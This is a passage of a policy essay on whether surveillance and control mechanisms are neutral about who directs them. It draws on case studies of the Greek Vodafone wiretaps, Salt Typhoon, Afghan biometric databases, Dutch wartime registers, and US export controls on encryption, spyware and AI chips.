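A defender of the value-neutrality thesis can reply that the strikers' real problems were the official's motive and the weak penalty. This is a good reply, because wanting to jail people for organising a strike is a vicious preference, so the example doesn't refute the strict thesis that Morrow attacks. Refuting it takes a case like overfishing, in which the users are fairly decent. The reply also suggests that the legislature should raise the penalty and leave the tool alone.

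The critic answers that the people who build a tool can often foresee what it will make easier. Morrow suspects that it is usually easier to predict which of several designs will do the least harm than to predict an invention's overall effect. For example, if a website about politicians' records is hard to use, only well-funded interest groups will bother with it, but if it is easy, some ordinary voters will use it too. Similarly, an engineer designing a log can see that searching by topic makes strikers easy to find, even without knowing who will win the next election. A log that investigators could search only by account number would make them harder to find.

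Morrow also argues that blaming human failings for a technology's harms is like blaming a toxic insecticide's harms on people's susceptibility to poison. The comparison fits overfishing better than it fits the official, who could have chosen not to order the list. Morrow is cautious about holding inventors responsible. Long-range effects are very hard to predict, and few engineers would build anything new if society might punish them for abuses they could not have imagined. That is a reason not to blame the engineer for everything a later government does, but it doesn't excuse ignoring a safer design that would have worked equally well.

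The defender has conceded that the official would not have ordered the list without the tool. The critic has conceded that the official already had the motive, that an official with no wish to spy would have left the tool alone, and that a heavier penalty could have deterred the official even though the tool made spying easier. They still disagree about how to divide the blame, but a legislature deciding whether to require the tool can act on the points they agree on.

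### Design features that make the principal matter more

Five features of a mechanism largely determine how much it matters who directs it: how much it lets that party see, how severe and reversible its actions are, who can change its rules, who learns when it is used, and whether the people affected can leave or appeal.

A mechanism that collects a wide range of data is easier to use for purposes nobody had in mind when they built it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Sfera, a face recognition system that Moscow introduced to speed up payments on the metro. Sfera draws on other databases, including passport records, and by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also used it to arrest past protesters ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. A ticket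 barrier that only counted coins would have been little use for this. Collecting a wide range of data can also make it more likely that someone else will come to direct the mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an agency monitoring AI chips would attract attackers just because of the information and power it held, even if the agency itself never misused them.

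Severity sets a limit on the harm a bad principal can do, and reversibility determines how much of that harm a better successor can repair. A company can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but nobody can reverse an air strike. One way to limit severity is to guarantee some uses that even a hostile principal cannot take away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip. The processor might always allow small, poorly connected clusters of chips to run anything, and permanently allow certain approved work, such as running models that experts had confirmed to be safe.

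How precisely the principal can choose its targets also matters. Aarne and Petrie contrast a licence for each chip, which lets a government shut down one particular user, with a region lock, under which a chip works only near an authorised server. Whoever runs the servers can decide where chips work but cannot single out one chip among its neighbours. To punish a newspaper with a region lock, a government would have to cut off everyone else in the area too, which would be politically harder.

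These limits last only as long as the rules behind them. If the principal can change the rules without anyone else's consent, a new principal can use a software update to turn a region lock into a system of individual licences. Requiring several states to approve a change would make that harder. Building the limit into the circuit would also make it harder, but engineers could not then easily correct a mistake.

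Telling people about each use makes detection more likely, as long as the notice is useful. Under the verification schemes that Aarne and Petrie describe, the chip's user always knows what information a request covers. By contrast, police officers who search the licence-plate cameras of the US company Flock Safety have to record a reason, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found these reasons were often too vague to audit. Publishing test results can also help. Amsterdam dropped a system for detecting welfare fraud after its evaluations showed that the system performed worse than the existing process.

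A principal gains less from abusing people who can leave, and the abuse is more likely to be exposed if they can appeal. A company that distrusts its cloud provider's monitoring can move its work to another provider. It has no such option with chips it has already bought if they need licences from a foreign government. Aarne and Petrie note that the user of a verification system could refuse an illegal demand, but this works only if refusing doesn't bring a penalty. The US kill switch bill allows a company to appeal a shutdown, but the shutdown would take effect first.

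### What the test cannot settle

Nobody can observe all four outcomes. A country can't have two governments in the same year, or both have and lack a mechanism. Igelström and colleagues give the example of a person who takes an umbrella and can never know for certain whether they would have got wet without it. Medical researchers get round this by comparing the averages of large groups that are otherwise alike. There are too few governments for that, and they differ in too many ways. A new government often arrives during a crisis, with new laws and a new police chief, and the crisis may be why it wants the surveillance tool. If arrests then go up, it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

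In their six-country comparison, Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. That counts against the idea that only autocrats' tools are dangerous. But each country had a different system with a different purpose, and the study did not estimate what each government would have done without its system. It therefore cannot show whether any of the systems would have had different effects under another government. Sania and colleagues also stress that six cases are too few to generalise from, and they left features that might restrain abuse for later work.

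A mechanism can also affect who directs it in the future. If a government uses the topic search to jail the opposition's organisers, it may win an election it would otherwise have lost. Counting one year's arrests would miss this effect, which could be the most important one.

The test is more useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them. An engineer can keep the imagined government fixed, switch from a topic search to an account search, and ask what that government could no longer do easily. The answer is still a forecast, but the engineer doesn't need two similar countries to reach it.

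People using the test still have to choose which outcomes to count. A location check on AI chips might stop the same number of smuggled chips under two US administrations, which would make it neutral by that measure. But if one administration also used it to pressure a country with few chips of its own, that country would count its lost access and conclude that the check was not neutral. People can also agree on the count and disagree about whether the outcomes are good. Two officials might both accept that the topic search led to 2 extra arrests under one government and 20 under the other, but one might think the 20 arrests were wrongful while the other thinks they prevented riots.

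## Surveillance systems that came under new control

Surveillance and record systems in Greece, the United States, Afghanistan and the Netherlands became available to people their builders never meant to serve. There is at least some evidence of what these people did with each system. The test in the previous section also requires knowing what they would have achieved without it. That has to be estimated, and some of the estimates are poor.

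### Wiretaps on the Greek government

Phone companies build wiretapping, called lawful interception, into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer that supplied Vodafone Greece's exchanges, made one program that copied a suspect's calls to a police line. An optional second program kept a list of authorised requests, so that an auditor could check the active taps against the list and find any that nobody had approved. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains that Vodafone received the tapping program in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the one that listed requests. Greece's legal procedure for using such a system took effect only in March 2005.

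In August 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, somebody planted software in Vodafone's exchanges that switched on the tapping program and hid the taps from the company's staff. The software copied the calls of about 100 people to a set of prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, the mayor of Athens, journalists and peace activists. The taps ran until March 2005. Vodafone found them only because the intruders had botched an update in January, which stopped some text messages from arriving and set off a fault report. Nobody has found any recordings. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. The company had probably warned the listeners by removing the software at once, and it later lost access logs and visitor books that might have identified them.

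Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who the listeners were. In The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), an anonymous former US intelligence official said that the Greek government had secretly allowed the US National Security Agency (NSA) to install the taps to watch for terrorists during the Games. By this account, the agency later turned them back on without permission and listened to Greek officials. The regulator's timeline partly fits this account, since the intruders removed some of the software on 28 September and planted new software within a week. The NSA's director at the time declined to discuss the matter. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer in 2015, and Statewatch's *GREECE* records that a prosecutor proposed putting the officer on trial.

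Without the built-in program, the listeners could have bugged an office or recruited an aide, and might well have learned some of the prime minister's secrets anyway. They were skilled enough to write the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure type of exchange, so they could perhaps have written their own tapping program, though with more work and more risk of discovery. The built-in program probably made the biggest difference to how many people they could listen to. Following 100 people for seven months by older methods would have taken a large team on the streets of Athens.

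The network encrypted calls over the air but not within the exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that end-to-end encryption makes legal wiretaps very difficult. A state that wants to be able to tap any phone with a warrant therefore has a reason to leave calls unencrypted inside the network, where an intruder can also listen to them.

### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap law

The US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, when police feared that digital exchanges would make phones harder to tap. According to EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, the law requires carriers to help officers set up wiretaps or obtain call records if the officers have a court order or other lawful authority, and it forbids interception without such authority. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, extended the requirement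 from telephones to broadband and internet calling, with no change in who was directing it.

In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into telecom carriers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine victims, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. That November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the group had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the campaign affected more than 80 countries.

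The information about court orders may have been especially valuable. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the phones the FBI is tapping to learn which of its agents the FBI has found.

Even so, the intruders would have done serious damage if CALEA had never existed. They were inside the carriers' networks and could reach call records without using an interception system. Carriers would also have carried out some wiretaps under other laws and kept some record of them. The clearest effect of the interception systems was to give the intruders a convenient place to find out about US surveillance. It is not publicly known how far the intruders also used those systems to listen to calls, so the systems' total effect could be modest or very large.

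The official findings since then are mostly about the security of the wider network. Gallagher reports that CISA commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. That may be too confident, because one of the weaknesses the study found was in an old protocol called SS7, and former officials told Gallagher that the intruders used SS7 for early scouting but not to get in.

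In response to the hack, the House Select Committee on China investigated three Chinese state-owned carriers. Its August 2026 report, *Stranger Pings*, found that they had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators denied or revoked their licences, and that unusual internet routing had coincided with known Chinese hacks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the three networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. In *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Chinese experts say the charge has no factual basis. A coincidence in timing is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain how anyone reached the wiretap systems.

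An FBI official called the threat "still very much ongoing" in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November, so carriers have a clearer duty to build the wiretaps than to protect them.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, the United States and other donors paid for several large databases of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The largest American one, started in 2004, was for people who might pose a security risk, but it soon included Afghans who applied for jobs on US bases or worked on US-funded projects. In a guide, the US military then told troops to enrol everyone living in their area, and the journalist Annie Jacobsen reports that the Pentagon aimed to cover 80 per cent of the population. The database eventually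 held at least 2.5 million Afghan records. Each expansion had a military rationale, but it also increased the number of people a later enemy could identify.

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many people feared that the group had captured a complete list of its opponents and the equipment to identify anyone on it. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems, and the evidence differs considerably between them.

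| System | Original purpose | Evidence about the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| US handheld scanners | Checking suspects and local staff | Captured some scanners; reportedly used one on a detainee and got no match |
| National identity cards | Identifying citizens | Control the system and still issue cards |
| Army and police payroll | Paying staff and removing false names | Accounts conflict about whether they ever had access |
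| Army and police biometrics | Keeping criminals and Taliban members out | Access unknown |
| Supreme Court payroll | Paying judges | Judges believe they used it; unconfirmed |
| Intelligence service payroll | Paying staff | A former official said they seized it; unverified |

The strongest account of the Taliban using biometrics comes from a former military commander, who told Human Rights Watch that they held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. They told him they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if he had. They found no match and eventually let him go, so his account is good evidence that the Taliban were trying to use biometrics but doesn't show that they succeeded. Other accounts are less direct. Judges relayed a report from a messaging group that fingerprints had helped officials identify a judge at a passport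 office, and a Taliban commander boasted to a reporter that his unit was accessing national databases.

The captured scanners may have been less useful than people feared. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases* cites an MIT Technology Review investigation, which found that the scanners gave only limited access to the data because most of it sat on secure remote servers. But two US military sources told Human Rights Watch that a scanner could hold several thousand profiles in its memory, including which US agency a person had worked for. Even that small part of the database would put the people named in great danger.

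The payroll system worried investigators more, since it held home addresses and the names of relatives. A former Afghan official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it, but a former government adviser said that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US government had removed the servers. An anonymous British caseworker said in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that somebody took down the main biometrics database as the city fell and deleted the payroll records remotely about three weeks later. The last two accounts differ in their details, but in both, the Taliban did not get a working payroll database.

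Killings of former soldiers are much better documented than the use of databases to find them. Human Rights Watch recorded 47 killings or enforced disappearances in the first two and a half months. In *Hunted by the Taliban* (2025), Lighthouse Reports verified at least 110 killings since 2023 and considers that an undercount. Three former soldiers said that the Taliban had tortured them for colleagues' contact details. One recalled being asked about a particular man, who was dead by the time the prisoner got out. The Taliban could therefore find many victims without any biometric system. A fingerprint would matter most for someone who had moved away and taken a false name, because neighbours and old colleagues could no longer identify them.

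Britain's Ministry of Defence accidentally leaked the details of about 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to the UK. A government review by Paul Rimmer, a former senior intelligence official, concluded in 2025 that being on the list was unlikely to add much to a person's danger, partly because the Taliban already had other sources of information. The caseworker disagreed about what the Taliban could have done without the list, telling the committee that deleting the databases had left them with scraps that took two years to piece together, so the leak gave them valuable confirmation. According to *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*, from the EU asylum agency (EUAA), the caseworker compiled the names of 200 people allegedly killed after the leak, but accepts that nobody can prove the leak was the reason.

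Some Afghans foresaw the danger and hid their professions when they signed up for the national identity card, including five judges and a former deputy commander who said he was a farmer. This probably protected them, but it also made the register less accurate for the government that built it. The system has continued under the Taliban, and Afghanistan had issued 18.3 million cards by October 2026, according to *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026).

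### Dutch population registers under German occupation

Dutch towns had kept population registers for ordinary administration since the nineteenth century. The registers recorded people's addresses, relatives and religion. Germany invaded in May 1940 and took control of the registers, which largely the same clerks continued to run. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who oversaw them, designed an identity card for the occupiers that was extremely hard to forge. In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Roughly 140,000 of them counted as Jews under the Nazi definition. From July 1942 onwards, the Germans deported about 107,000 people to the camps, and about 5,000 of them survived.

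About 73 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. If the Dutch rate had matched the Belgian one, about 46,000 more people would have lived. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson partly attribute the high Dutch death rate to the country's population registers.

Other historians doubt that the registers explain most of that gap. The occupiers also made lists of Jews in Belgium and France, and the Paris police built a large card file from their lists. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, give more weight to the German police's unusual freedom in running deportations from the Netherlands, and to the late growth of networks that could hide people. Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), found that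 survival varied widely between Dutch towns. Registration cannot easily explain those differences because it was much the same everywhere. Croes suggests that the German police hunted people in hiding more fiercely in some districts.

Croes' finding doesn't show that the registers were harmless, though, because a factor that was the same in every Dutch town could still have raised the death rate in all of them. Without the registers, the Germans would presumably have issued the same order and relied on people to come forward. Many would have done so, because in early 1941 few could have imagined the death camps. But evading the order was riskier for someone whose religion was already on a card at the town hall, and it was harder to live under a false name when the police could check an identity card against the register. The registers probably led to more deaths, but the evidence does not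 allow a reliable estimate of how many.

The Dutch resistance thought population records mattered. In March 1943, eight months after the deportations of Jews began, a group disguised as policemen set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed perhaps 15 per cent of its records.

### How typical are these cases?

These four disasters do not show how often such disasters happen. Police in many democracies have tapped phones under warrant for decades without any known foreign takeover, and Denmark and Sweden run detailed population registers that help people vote and collect their pensions. Going without a register also does harm. McConvey reports that millions of Afghans returning from abroad face obstacles to getting an identity card. Judging all such systems by Amsterdam in 1942 would overestimate the risk and overlook most of the benefits. Prevelakis and Spinellis, who knew the Greek case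 well, wrote in 2007 that major network break-ins were "exceedingly uncommon".

That remark looks dated after Salt Typhoon. It is also hard to know how many of the years without reported abuse were actually free of it, because successful wiretappers leave few traces. Vodafone's intruders might have gone unnoticed if they had tested their update properly. The Intercept describes a 2012 NSA presentation about exploiting other countries' lawful interception systems, with Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. So the known cases leave out both the systems that worked well and the abuses that nobody discovered.

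Lawful control does not guarantee proper use. In 2019 the Greek prime minister brought the national intelligence service under his office. In 2022 Greeks learned that the service had monitored the leader of an opposition party.

Nobody seems to have assembled anything close to a fair sample of surveillance systems. Researchers would have to list the systems while they were new, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow each one for the same length of time. They would decide in advance what counted as a change of principal and what counted as abuse. They would also need comparable places without such a system, an estimate of undetected abuses, and a count of the crimes solved and services delivered.

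Even if such a sample contained no takeovers, the risk could still be worrying. Suppose researchers followed 50 systems for 20 years each and found none. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk was below about 3 in 1,000. If the risk were that high, a system that ran for 30 years would have a nearly 9 per cent chance of coming under new control. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the new holder could do with the system, so it might be tolerable for a list of parking permits but not for a list of everyone's religion.

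### Two lessons that transfer

Data outlasts the purpose it was collected for. The Dutch clerks who recorded a family's religion in 1930 had no reason to think of deportation, and changing the law later did not remove the entry. The same would be true of a register of AI chips or a log of what people asked a model, and such records can change hands in a bankruptcy as well as a war. Deleting old records is the obvious precaution, and doing it every month is much safer than relying on somebody to have the time and the password when the government falls, as apparently happened in Kabul.

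A capability built for one authorised party is also a target for others. In Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both draw this conclusion from the Greek case, and Bellovin adds that careful logging matters. Deleting the capability is not a solution, because a wiretap system must keep working to be useful to the police, and so must a circuit that can shut down a chip. Builders can make either one harder to use secretly, for example by having it reject any command that has no matching entry in a separate record of approved requests. Vodafone's exchanges had the tapping program but no such record.

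## Export controls and their changing purposes

Intruders in Greece and occupiers in the Netherlands took over systems that others had built. A mechanism's purpose can also change while the same office keeps running it, as has happened repeatedly with export controls.

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. The hardest cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list that describes such items by their technical features. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why BIS controls the item and where it is going. BIS chairs a process that also includes the Departments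 of Defense, State and Energy. Exporters who wilfully break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face large fines. According to the CRS report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and incurred penalties of about $213 million.

The list sets out when an exporter needs a licence. Whether officials grant one depends on a separate review policy, under which they may presume approval, presume denial or weigh each application on its merits. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as practically a ban. A government can therefore turn what is practically a ban into routine trade without changing the list. Most listed items have long needed a licence for export to China, but until shortly before 2021 BIS waived the requirement for many civilian buyers (Congressional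 Research Service, 2021).

The law gives the government wide discretion over the purposes of export controls. As the Congressional Research Service (2020) explains, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control dual-use exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and almost any aim can count as foreign policy. The act also exempts BIS from the duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments, so the agency can change its review policy overnight. It can also act on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

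### Who has to agree

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris, was not based on a treaty, and eventually had 17 members. The members had to agree unanimously on common lists of controlled items. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

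Members had to agree unanimously on the lists, and Britain and other European members had more trade with the Soviet bloc to lose. The lists therefore tended to be shorter than the United States wanted, so it kept a longer one of its own. The unanimity rule also made exceptions harder to get, because one strict member could block a sale that all the others supported.

The United States changed how it used its veto as its foreign policy changed. During the détente of the 1970s, it asked for more exceptions than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it adopted a policy of approving no exceptions for the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, CoCom restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union, but by the mid-1980s it treated China more leniently, because Washington now saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Needing the agreement of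 16 allies limited what the United States could add to the list, but did much less to keep the list's purpose from changing.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members still agree on the control lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale. If one member refuses a sale, it notifies the others, and any of them may then make the sale itself. The members have no common adversary, and they agreed in their founding document not to direct the arrangement against any state. They can therefore agree that an item is sensitive without agreeing on who should be denied it. Consensus also gives Russia a veto over new entries. Since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, several members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have introduced similar controls on quantum computers and other items without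 waiting for consensus.

The United States can make its own controls broader, and introduce them faster, than those it agrees with other countries, because it needs nobody's consent. They can also apply to foreign firms. In 2020 BIS claimed authority over chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, using US technology, software or equipment. But when the United States acts alone, foreign firms may sell what American firms cannot. After restricting chipmaking equipment in 2022, Washington had to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls. Unilateral controls are also the easiest to turn to a new purpose, because no other country has to agree to the change.

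### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. The State Department licensed exports with advice from the National Security Agency, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher using about 120 computers found one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys available to American customers were far too long to find this way.

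In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in key recovery, which would let police with legal authority obtain a user's key. A control designed for foreign intelligence now also served domestic policing. Software companies preferred to sell one product everywhere, so the export condition might have put key recovery into products sold in the United States too, although Congress had never required it there.

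The companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and cryptographers argued in court that publishing source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Encryption stayed on the list, but permission became easy to get. The old policy was still doing some damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak "export-grade" keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

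### Spyware

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists found that governments in the Middle East and North Africa had been using European surveillance products against their critics. In December 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control exports of equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and of tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device works. Supporters hoped licensing would keep these products from governments that would use them against dissidents.

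Security researchers were alarmed because they use similar tools to test whether a system is safe. The new entries also covered technical knowledge for developing intrusion software, which could include an explanation of how to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A researcher might have needed a licence before warning a foreign company that its product was insecure. When BIS proposed a rule to implement the entries in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

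The drafters had run into a basic limit of control lists. A list can describe what a program does, but a security test differs from an attack on a dissident mostly in who runs the program and on whom. A licensing official has to judge that, and may judge badly or not care. In 2015 Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company that had sold spyware to repressive governments, a licence covering dozens of countries. It revoked the licence in 2016, though the Wassenaar entry had not changed. Since 2021, EU law has required officials to consider the risk of repression when they license surveillance exports. That makes the purpose explicit, but national governments still apply the law.

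### Watching through a hub and cutting others off

A state can also control foreigners' access to something without stopping goods at a border. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to form hubs because each new user gains most by joining the system that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of exploiting it, can collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also deny rivals access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

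Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. A bank without SWIFT struggles to deal with foreign banks, even though SWIFT doesn't move the money itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's American data centre so it could trace terrorists' money. The public learned of this only in 2006. SWIFT later changed where it stored European messages, and the EU and the United States negotiated an agreement on access.

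The EU first used this chokepoint in 2012, when it ordered SWIFT to cut off sanctioned Iranian banks during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. SWIFT reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2018 the United States left the deal and pressed SWIFT to disconnect the banks again. The EU still supported the deal, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. SWIFT had used much the same procedure to enforce European policy in 2012 and to undermine it in 2018. Its member banks owned it throughout, but their ownership did little to protect it from a government that could threaten its access to the US financial system.

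The theory helps explain why Washington has so much power over AI chips. Most of the best chips are American designs, and even foreign factories depend on American tools. But each use of a chokepoint gives the target another reason to build a way around it. Critics argue that chip controls encourage China to make its own chips, while the Congressional Research Service points out that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Both can be true, and it is hard to tell how much the controls have added to that effort.

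### AI chips for China

BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022 with the stated security aim of slowing China's development of advanced computing, including for military use. Nvidia then made modified chips for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second so that they fell outside the restrictions. BIS restricted those chips too in 2023, and Nvidia designed the slower H20. This is a good argument for giving BIS discretion, since a company can design around any fixed threshold.

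In 2025 the Trump administration used the same powers for bargaining and revenue as well. It first required a licence for the H20 on security grounds. It also told makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell to China, but lifted that requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

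In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 per cent payment. US law forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the administration arranged to collect the money through an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but a BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. When they arrive for testing, they incur a 25 per cent tariff, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that the testing rule and the tariff together are effectively an export fee.

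The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but changed how applications are reviewed. To avoid a presumption of denial, an exporter must certify that US customers will face no delays, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts remote use more broadly.

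| Transaction | US policy |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips exported from the United States to users in China | Case-by-case review, with testing and a 25 per cent tariff |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Presumption of denial |
| AI chips for data centres anywhere that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence required; existing data centres have 90 days to get one |
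| AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies |

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them would reach the limit.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 policy in a bureau statement: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." He added that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump citing jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers in support of the policy. Others who favour sales think the sales could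 keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

Critics such as CNAS object on security grounds that the H200 is a significant step up from anything China makes itself. Some former officials also object to trading national security decisions for money or concessions, noting that the United States used to refuse when China tried to negotiate on such terms. The rare earth deal is more difficult for them to criticize, because American weapons need magnets too, and giving up one control to get them could leave the country safer. But the deal also showed Beijing that restricting magnets works. The payments have a weaker security justification, since taking 25 per cent of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. They also give the government a reason to approve sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, it would receive $7,500 for each one sold.

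It is unclear whether the payments are legal, and it may be hard to get a court to decide. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments on both sides and notes that no court seems to have interpreted the ban on licence fees. It is also uncertain who could sue. Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff, but if they sued and won, the government could refuse their licences. A legal limit does little to hold a control to its purpose if the only companies that could enforce it risk being refused licences when they win.

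Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed the totals in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*. According to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

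These figures allow a rough test of neutrality. If the companies would have sold all 3.4 million chips without licensing, a government that refused every application would have stopped 3.4 million sales, while the actual policy stopped about 2.5 million. The effect of the same licence requirement would then have depended on the policy of whoever ran it. But companies may ask for more than they expect to sell, and approved chips may not be delivered. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that by August China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and that most of each buyer's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If Beijing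 would have kept most of the chips out anyway, the US policy made much less difference to how many arrived.

Security became a prominent concern again in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect the Singapore-based company of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) notes that the administration issued its remote-access rule on the day Trump left for a trip where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Within days, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had approvals to do so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, said that no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

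The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS still issued the rule and will process the licences, but this time other parts of the government decided what it should require, and they needed no election or change in the law to do so.

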